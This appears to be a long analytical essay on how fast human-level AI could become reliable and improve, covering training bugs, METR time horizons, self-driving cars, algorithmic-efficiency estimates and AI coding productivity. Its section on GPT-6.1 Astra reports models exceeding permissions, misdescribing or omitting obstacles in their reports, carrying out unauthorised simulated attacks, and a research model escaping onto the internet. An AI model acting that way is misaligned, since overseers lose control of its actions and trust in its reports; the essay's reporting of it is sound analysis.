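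Two years later, Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about eight a day. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty chips, 72 to the chips' memory and 54 to software bugs. Six came from silent data corruption, in which a chip calculates a wrong result and reports no error. The run used more than sixteen times as many chips as OPT-175B, so it had roughly a quarter as many interruptions per chip per day, although the two teams counted them differently. Engineers had to do significant repairs by hand only three times. Meta had therefore become much better at keeping a run going, but it was using a familiar method. A team with a new method might start with reliability closer to that of 2022.

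A bug that OpenAI's engineers described in April 2025 was harder to trace. While training GPT-4.5, they were investigating several problems with different symptoms and voted on the most likely cause. The function that adds up lists of numbers in the PyTorch library got the fewest votes, but when an engineer fixed a bug in it, all the symptoms disappeared. The bug had made the function read from the wrong place in memory in rare cases that depended on the data.

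Faulty software can remain in use even after its developers have corrected the fault. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a security flaw that its AI agents had found in Brotli, a common data-compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, without knowing that it was dangerous, but had not released a new version.

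Faults can also appear after training, when a company runs the finished model for its customers. In September 2025, Anthropic described three overlapping bugs that had made its Claude models worse. The first began on 5 August and sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model until a routine change on 29 August made it more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The second bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for chips) and sometimes caused the system to discard the most probable next word.

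Anthropic's regular tests did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the mixture of symptoms confused them. They deployed a fix for the first bug on 4 September, a month after it appeared.

Testing can also be faulty. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) revised the model's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had run the test with the wrong settings.

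None of these faults delayed anything by years. Each interruption in the Llama 3 run set training back by well under an hour on average, and the first of Anthropic's bugs lasted about a month. But companies can describe only the bugs they have found, and they seldom publish a logbook for a model that failed. The cases show that engineers can build useful systems despite frequent faults, but not how much better those systems would have been without the faults nobody noticed.

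### Working once and working reliably

A product has to succeed nearly every time, not just once in a demonstration. To show the difference, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

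Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, METR initially estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon had grown almost fivefold in nine months, while the 80% horizon had less than doubled. METR explained that the newer model did unusually well on the longer tasks. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, however, and in METR's original study, published in March 2025, the two horizons had grown at about the same rate.

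METR finds the horizons by fitting a curve of this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The first estimates for Opus 4.5 imply that b is about 0.585. Extending the curve to a 99% success rate gives a task length of seven seconds. For the older and weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same calculation gives 38 seconds. Neither figure is believable, since METR found that the models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take a person under four minutes. The curve fits the middle of the range and is a poor guide to high reliability. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take hundreds of tasks with hardly any faulty ones among them, because a single badly written task in a hundred would use up the whole permitted error.

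Performance on long tasks is now hard to measure too. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours", but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The margins of error were already wide, with a range for Opus 4.5 of under two hours to more than twenty.

METR also scores most of its tasks automatically, which can make a success look more complete than it is. In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from real open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but when researchers read a sample of it, they found none that the projects could have accepted without changes. Some of it lacked documentation or proper tests, for example.

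In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy argued that each further "nine" of reliability between a demonstration and a product takes about the same amount of work. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, one that succeeds 99% of the time has two, and so on. By this rule, a system with five nines, which fails once in 100,000 attempts, takes five times as much work as a first demonstration with one nine. Karpathy guessed from memory that his team at Tesla had gained two or three nines in about five years, or roughly one every two years.

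Under the same rule, a product can go from useless to useful suddenly even though it improves steadily. If the demonstration works 90% of the time, customers will only accept 99.99%, and each tenfold cut in failures takes two years, the product attracts no customers until the sixth year after the demonstration.

Rodney Brooks expects a much larger difference, writing that getting something to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than getting it to work for a few dozen satisfied customers. If he means this literally, the first demonstration is at most a hundredth of the work, compared with a fifth in Karpathy's example. But Brooks counts more than the engineering that removes errors, which is what Karpathy means. He includes supply chains, customer support and persuading businesses to change how they work. His example of slow adoption is Unix, where much of the delay had nothing to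 do with defects. Bell Labs began developing this operating system in 1969, a free version called Linux followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012.

### Forty years of self-driving cars

Both men draw on self-driving cars, which have the longest record of any AI product that must almost never fail. Brooks attended a talk in 1987 in which the engineer Ernst Dickmanns showed a car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of 2,849 miles, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. They had to steer the remaining 50 or so miles themselves, and couldn't predict when they would need to take over.

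In 2012, one of Google's experimental cars took Brooks onto a highway and back safely. The project later became Waymo, which opened a paid driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which Brooks considers tiny compared with the number of cars there. On a recent trip, the car left him somewhere other than his house, despite his spending more than twenty minutes on the line with customer support.

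The Phoenix service began 33 years after Dickmanns's drive. Most of that time can't count as debugging, because the early cars lacked today's sensors, maps and neural networks. The main parts existed by the time of Brooks's ride in 2012, and a public service then took eight years to reach one favourable city and twelve to reach San Francisco. That fits Karpathy's estimate of several years for a few nines of reliability.

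The cars are now good at ordinary driving. Waymo estimates that, over 127 million miles up to September 2025, they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. They still fail in rare situations. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and so many asked at once that the answers came late. Cars stood still at junctions and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed the problem, because it arose only when many cars asked for help at once.

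An estimate based on driving is likely to overstate how long human-level AI would take to become reliable, because a car has one attempt at each junction and a mistake can kill somebody. In most intellectual work, people can catch mistakes before they do harm, for example by reading a draft contract before anyone signs it. The comparison with driving is fairer for an AI system that acts without supervision, like the one in Byrnes's test, which has to build a billion-dollar company on its own.

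### A model that worked too independently

Reliability also includes staying within instructions, and a company may hold back a system that works well because of how it behaves. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant for longer tasks with less human help, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model exceeded its permissions without checking back, and that it did not always describe its actions accurately.

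Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. A persistent system will sometimes continue when it should have stopped to ask. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to weigh the model's persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

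The problem was also partly new. Weeks before, OpenAI had reported that the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra was itself more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. How well a model keeps to its instructions therefore depends a good deal on the test, and a newer version can be worse.

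The Journal called the decision one of the clearest signs that misbehaving agents could slow the industry, but the delay was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement and at most seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. OpenAI separately paused training for 11 days after a research model escaped onto the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

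OpenAI had not fully removed the fault. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or OpenAI relaxed it. OpenAI tells developers that the model may stop and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. The company suggests instructing the model to continue on reasonable assumptions but check before doing anything irreversible.

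Seven weeks is much shorter than the years premise 2 describes, though one case can't show how long the next delay would be. Such delays may also grow as systems improve. A weak program that exceeds its instructions does little damage, so its developers can release it and fix it later, but they have more reason to hold back a strong one.

### When a defective system is worth using

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode did about as well as the median contestant in programming competitions, although nearly all the programs it wrote were wrong. It generated up to a million programs for each problem, ran them on the examples in the question, discarded the roughly 99% that failed, and submitted at most ten of the rest. A system that is usually wrong can be useful if each attempt takes few resources and a person or another program can recognise a good one.

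If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a check always identifies a success, the average cost of a correct result is

(cost of one attempt + cost of one check) ÷ p

Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, and an AI system succeeds at it one time in four. Each attempt costs as much as fifteen minutes of the person's time, and checking the result takes the person thirty minutes. On average, a correct result then costs as much as (0.25 + 0.5) ÷ 0.25 = 3 hours of the person's time. If checking takes three hours instead, a correct result costs as much as thirteen hours, and the person should do the job alone, even though the system succeeds just as often.

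The check also has to be strict. Suppose it passes every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If the system is right one time in four, about 13% of the answers that pass are wrong. If it is right only one time in a hundred, 83% are wrong, and making more attempts does not lower that share. Repeated attempts also do not help when they all fail for the same reason, as Waymo's cars did at the dark traffic lights.

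Mathematical proofs written for a proof-checking program are close to the ideal case, because the program accepts only valid steps, though somebody still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. Running a company is close to the opposite extreme, because the results of a decision may take years to appear and nobody can make the same decision a hundred times and keep the best outcome. Models that omit obstacles from their reports make checking harder, since the reader has to redo part of the work to find out what is missing.

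In AI research, a full-sized training run is expensive and can take months to show whether it has succeeded, but an engineer can test a proposed change on a small network in an afternoon and discard it if it fails. An AI company could therefore get a lot of useful work out of an early human-level system that its customers would find too unreliable to use unsupervised.

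## How fast a first working version improves

According to premise 4, first versions improve slowly, so the makers of an unreliable first system couldn't fix it in a few months. If they could, its unreliability would matter only briefly. In Bostrom's formula, the speed of takeoff is optimization power divided by recalcitrance.

Suppose ten engineers are working on a Go program that plays badly, and each rating point takes one engineer two days. Their optimization power is ten engineer-days per day, the recalcitrance is two engineer-days per point, and the program gains five points a day. A year later they have fixed the obvious faults, and each point takes twenty engineer-days, so the same team gains only half a point a day. To return to the old pace, the company would need a hundred engineers, or tools that made each engineer ten times as productive.

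In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes uses the formula to explain how he differs from people who expect a fast takeoff from language models. They assume recalcitrance is high and rising steeply, but effort will rise even more steeply. Byrnes assumes recalcitrance will be low once a new paradigm does anything impressive, and guesses that reaching superintelligence would then take 0 to 30 person-years of research. Nobody has measured the recalcitrance of a human-level system, so the evidence has to come from other software.

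### Why hand-written software improves slowly

In his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet", Fred Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360, gave a general reason to expect slow progress. He separated the accidental difficulty of programming, which comes from tools such as slow computers and awkward languages, from the essential difficulty, which is deciding what the program must do in every case and making those decisions consistent. A payroll program, for example, has to follow the tax law of every place where it is used, and better tools don't reduce the number of rules it must implement.

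Brooks predicted that no single technique would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. If accidental difficulties take up a fraction *f* of the effort, removing all of them multiplies productivity by 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). Productivity doubles if *f* is one half, but a tenfold gain requires *f* to be nine tenths. Brooks thought earlier inventions had already removed too many of the accidental difficulties for *f* to be that large.

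The computer scientist Meir Lehman found that programs also become harder to improve as they age. He and Laszlo Belady studied successive releases of OS/360, and from 1974 he developed a set of laws about how software changes. One law holds that a program in real use must keep changing or become less and less satisfactory. Another holds that its structure becomes more complicated as it changes unless somebody works to simplify it. In the OS/360 data, the number of modules grew steadily from release to release, while the number affected by each release grew exponentially.

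Repairs can also cause new defects. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks puts the chance at 20–50% per repair. At 50%, fixing 100 defects creates 50 more, fixing those creates 25, and so on, for a total of about 200 repairs.

Lehman generalised his laws from particular programs, and not every program has followed them closely. He expected a program's growth to slow as its complexity increased, but in 2000 Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu reported that the Linux operating system had been growing at an increasing rate since 1994.

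The laws apply well to the software around an AI system, such as the code that prepares data or divides work among chips, but less well to the trained model. When engineers change the learning algorithm, they can train a new model from scratch, which has none of the old model's patches. Brooks's essential complexity remains, since a model that does payroll still has to learn the tax law. But engineers no longer have to write out the rules, so their progress depends more on finding good training material than on how many rules there are.

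### Whether minds get harder to design

Ramez Naam's argument, unlike Lehman's, would also apply to learned systems. He claims that as minds become more intelligent, the difficulty of designing them rises faster than their ability to design. In his best-known example, difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, and an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it can design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

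To get this figure, set the makers' capability at 1 and assume that they can just manage to design a mind of level 1. A mind of level n is n² times as hard to design. A designer with capability 2 can handle twice the difficulty, so n² = 2 and n is about 1.41. The successor is about 1.4 times as capable as the original makers, but only 71% as capable as the AI that designed it.

The example is inconsistent, because the makers have already built a level-2 AI, which should have been four times too hard for them. Naam's follow-up post, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", avoids the problem by assuming that level-1 makers can build a level-2 mind. That assumption gives the shrinking gains described earlier, which start at 40% and bring the successors close to level 4.

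The essayist Gwern Branwen replies to both versions in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He answers the 70% figure by pointing out that the AI could copy itself, which would give it a successor 100% as intelligent using hardly any resources. He objects that Naam, in the follow-up, gives every generation the same amount of computation. Naam's relation also means that each doubling of intelligence requires more computation than the last, but an AI that can obtain more computers or work for longer may be able to meet that requirement.

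The ceiling at level 4 disappears if each generation builds on the work of the one before. Suppose it takes n² units of work in total to reach level n, and an AI of level n does n units a month. Going from level 10 to level 11 takes 121 − 100 = 21 units, or 2.1 months. Going from level 100 to level 101 takes 201 units, or 2.01 months. The AI gains about one level every two months for as long as the assumptions hold. The same square law therefore still supports Naam's conclusion that there is no runaway, but not his conclusion that improvement stops.

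Gwern also argues that a takeoff can happen even if improvement eventually stops, as long as it stops far enough above human ability. Even Naam's ceiling is four times the capability of the entire team that built the first AI. Small advantages can also add up to large effects. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that the best program of 2016 would have won about 94% of single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches.

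None of this shows that difficulty grows with the square of intelligence. Economists have measured a related quantity, how much efficiency improves with research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares estimates of how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency followed Naam's square law, the figure would be 0.5, because each doubling of efficiency would need four times the research. The central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate, for the computing needed to run AI systems, is 1.07, which means that doubling the research makes them about 2.1 times as efficient.

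The central estimates are all well above 0.5, though Tadepalli's 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 and so includes it. Efficiency also isn't intelligence. A program that gives the same answers with half the computing is not twice as clever, so Naam could be wrong about efficiency and still right about minds. (A figure above 1 has a further importance if AI systems do the research themselves.)

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

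DeepMind's Go programs are the standard example of fast improvement after a first success. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind later published Elo ratings for four versions. On this scale, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Result |
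|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, a leading world player, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | Won 60 online games against professionals |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

The earlier versions learned first from human games, and AlphaGo Lee took several months to train. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after three days. The version in the table trained for 40 days. In December 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method for chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. In chess it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, after four hours of training. Those four hours took a lot of computing power, with 5,000 specialised chips producing practice games.

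The improved program was also simpler. AlphaGo Zero used one network where AlphaGo had used two, and it didn't use the descriptions of the board that programmers had written for earlier versions. Lehman expected hand-written software to become more complex as it was improved.

Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can simulate the game exactly and correctly determine who won. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training. A system learning to run companies could not get that much practice by founding real ones.

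Even in games, a clear score doesn't guarantee such fast improvement. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which also learned from wins and losses, was better than 99.8% of ranked human StarCraft II players in 2019, but unlike AlphaZero, it did not far surpass the best professionals. A program with a high rating can still have serious weaknesses. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program that exploited weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and won more than 97% of games against it. An amateur player learned the same strategy and won 14 games out of 15.

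The two years from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero also leave out the decades when Go programs were too weak to challenge a professional. Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would improve in a similar way during training. He compares it to AlphaZero, which he says takes a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human and then very little to make far stronger than any human. This analogy assumes that general intelligence resembles Go in this respect, so it isn't evidence about brain-like algorithms.

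### How quickly language models have become cheaper to train

Language models deal with messy subjects that have no perfect score, so they are a better guide to human-level AI. Researchers usually measure progress in language models by how much less computing is needed each year to train a model to the same standard. If that amount falls threefold a year, a model that now takes 900 chips running for a month to train will take 300 chips next year and 100 the year after, for the same month of training.

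Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated about the same rate from models dating from 2012 to 2023. They considered only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and judged each model by how well it did this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and assumed that

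capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra computing helps and b measures the quality of the algorithm. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, within which only the amount of computing should differ. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. But k rests on only twelve models, and one family gives a rate of 4 while another gives 20.

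The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, Scher measured how fast the least computing used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a factor of 16 a year. An average with subjective weights was about 60, and the factors for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000. After a commenter suggested that a few wasteful models had distorted the result, Scher removed two of them, which lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16.

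| Estimate | Fall in training compute per year | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 times | Text prediction after pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times | Test results of leading models | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | 16 to 60 times | Cheapest model to match an earlier score, 2023–2025 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |

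Scher's figure is higher partly because catching up is easier than leading. A company that is catching up already knows the goal is possible, and it can train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation. Some of the newer models also reason at length before they answer, which reduces the computing needed for training but increases the computing needed for each answer.

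The catch-up rate therefore helps predict how soon other companies could copy a first human-level system. If the first one took 100,000 chips to train, a rate of 16 would let a rival match it a year later with about 6,000. The catch-up rate does not measure how fast the best system itself improves, and the two lower estimates are closer to that speed.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's own best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

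### Where the gains came from

If efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms are not that different. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, and much of the rest from a few inventions that become more valuable as models grow.

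In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main inventions on small models. Earlier research had estimated a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023, but the inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They concluded that most of the rest came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage in these experiments was 6.3 times for a model trained with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times for one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. Over that range, each tenfold increase in computing multiplied the advantage by about 2.6.

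A company could therefore have adopted the Transformer in 2018, then changed nothing except to buy more chips each year, and its algorithm would have seemed to improve each time. However, the experiments were very small, so to explain the gains in large models, the researchers had to extrapolate the pattern to models trained with about a hundred thousand times more computing than any they had tested. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the pattern as only weak evidence against projecting past progress into the future.

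In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold in efficiency since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes the Transformer itself and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. He attributes other gains to better data and to adjustments for particular chips. The gains from these adjustments are limited because a chip can't be more than fully used.

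Byrnes's example is nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains a model for $73. On a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, the model matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from adjustments to the chips and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to show that his account could fit the total, so they don't confirm the account.

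Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and some of his readers disagreed with him. One listed more than a dozen newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including Muon, a training method that the reader credited with a twofold gain. Gundlach replied that their study covered only inventions up to mid-2023. Byrnes first estimated the improvement in the core algorithm at three to five times, then raised it to ten after these comments.

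### Whether a new paradigm would improve in the same way

A high rate of progress over many years is not simply evidence against premise 4. If algorithms become six times as efficient every year for six years, the final version is more than 46,000 times as efficient as the first. The first version must therefore have been very far from the best possible one, and developers needed six years to close the gap. If they had come close to the limit within months, progress would have been fast at first and then stopped.

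Byrnes describes two schools of thought about how fast a new method improves. One holds that the method leaves room for a huge number of improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find. The other, which he associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, holds that developers soon get near the best that a method can do with the chips and data they have. In 2018 Christiano suggested that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the equipment, data and non-AI software of 2017, could nearly match that year's AI systems in about three years, or 60 person-years, while the whole field had taken decades.

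Byrnes thinks the record of language models fits Christiano's view better, though he doesn't consider it strong evidence. He gives two reasons why brain-like AI may not go through the same long series of gains as language models. It would not get its abilities from training text, so developers would not have to spend years improving that text. He also expects it to need little computing, so engineers could try out changes much faster than they can with a large language model.

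Both reasons depend on properties of an algorithm that nobody has found. If the algorithm needed huge training runs, engineers would test changes slowly, as they do now. It might also learn well only from carefully chosen experience, in which case engineers would have to improve that experience much as they improve training text today.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post, who had worked for a long time in a laboratory that builds detailed models of the cortex, doubts that brain-like AI would improve suddenly. The commenter expects that reproducing how the cortex learns would take a lot of experimentation, and that the result might not be much more efficient than a language model, because engineers designed language models to run on computers, and the cortex evolved to work in living tissue. Such systems might therefore work badly for some time before they worked well.

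Byrnes agrees about the experiments but says researchers have been doing them for decades. He expects engineers to make the algorithm run efficiently while it can still handle only toy problems, since some are already trying. He thinks that by the time it does something important that language models can't do better and more cheaply, it will be close to superintelligence. On this view, brain-like AI does improve slowly, as premise 4 requires, but during years when few people outside the field have reason to watch it.

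## What changes when AI does the engineering

The schedules and overruns described so far come from projects in which people wrote the code. At some companies, AI now writes most of the code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and tools in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. If AI now does most of the coding, the number of years that premise 2 allows for engineering may be out of date.

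The size of the correction depends on how much of a project is coding. Fred Brooks gave it a sixth of the schedule, with a third for planning and half for testing. If AI makes coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the project takes

1/3 + 1/2 + (1/6 ÷ 10) = 0.85

of its original time, a saving of only 15%. If testing speeds up equally, the project takes

1/3 + (1/2 + 1/6) ÷ 10 = 0.4

of its original time, so it runs 2.5 times faster.

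This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s). A three-year engineering stage would shrink to about two and a half years in the first example above, and to a little over 14 months in the second. Even instant coding would make Brooks's project only 1.2 times faster. Instant coding and testing would make it three times faster, because planning would still take a third of the original time.

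The law assumes that the other parts of the job take as long as before, but they may take more or less time. Faster coding gives reviewers more to read, so review may take longer. Faster coding can also shorten planning, since a team that can build a prototype in an afternoon has less to decide in advance.

### Trials with experienced programmers

The best early experiment found that AI slowed programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The tasks with AI took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

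The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown it found is out of date. The gap between the developers' beliefs about their speed and their measured times still matters, because many later figures rely on programmers' own estimates.

METR, where the researchers work, began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones, but the margins of error were wide enough that neither result rules out a small slowdown.

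METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis, tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favoured large effects.

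People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged themselves.

### From code to finished software

Both experiments timed single tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to the code afterwards by following a software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting it.

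The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's share of the increase, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The increase began with a jump of about 12% and grew as developers used the tools more.

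Developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare each new user only with people who had not yet started, gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was keen on AI and didn't limit what developers could spend on it.

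Output rose by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase small enough to be due to chance. This fits Lehman's observation that programs become harder to change as they age, although the newer code also used more modern technology.

Reviewers had more work to do. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while its reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure misses many defects.

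*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, drawing on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

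Much less of the extra code reached users. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, reports that the developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, puts the increase in releases at only 20%, compared with 741% for lines of code. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

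They explain the difference by weak links, meaning steps that people still have to do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity near zero means that more AI work is worth little unless human work grows with it. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of −3. If AI and human effort start with equal weight, which is an assumption for illustration, and AI effort grows by a factor s while human effort stays fixed, output grows by a factor of

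(½ × s⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

When s rises by 180%, to 2.8, output grows by 24%. Even if s rose without limit, output would grow by only 26%. Amdahl's law has the same form with an exponent of −1, and would allow output to double in that limit, so the measured gains are smaller than it would suggest. But the estimate describes teams that still work much as they did before, and they may learn to reorganise around the new tools.

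### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun went much faster than anything in these studies. Bun runs JavaScript programs, and Sumner had built it in the language Zig. In May 2026 he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language that rules out many common memory errors. Sumner reports that this took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). He believes three engineers would have needed about a year.

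These figures come from an insider. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released. The result is easier to check. In July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found convincing signs that it was running on the new version of Bun.

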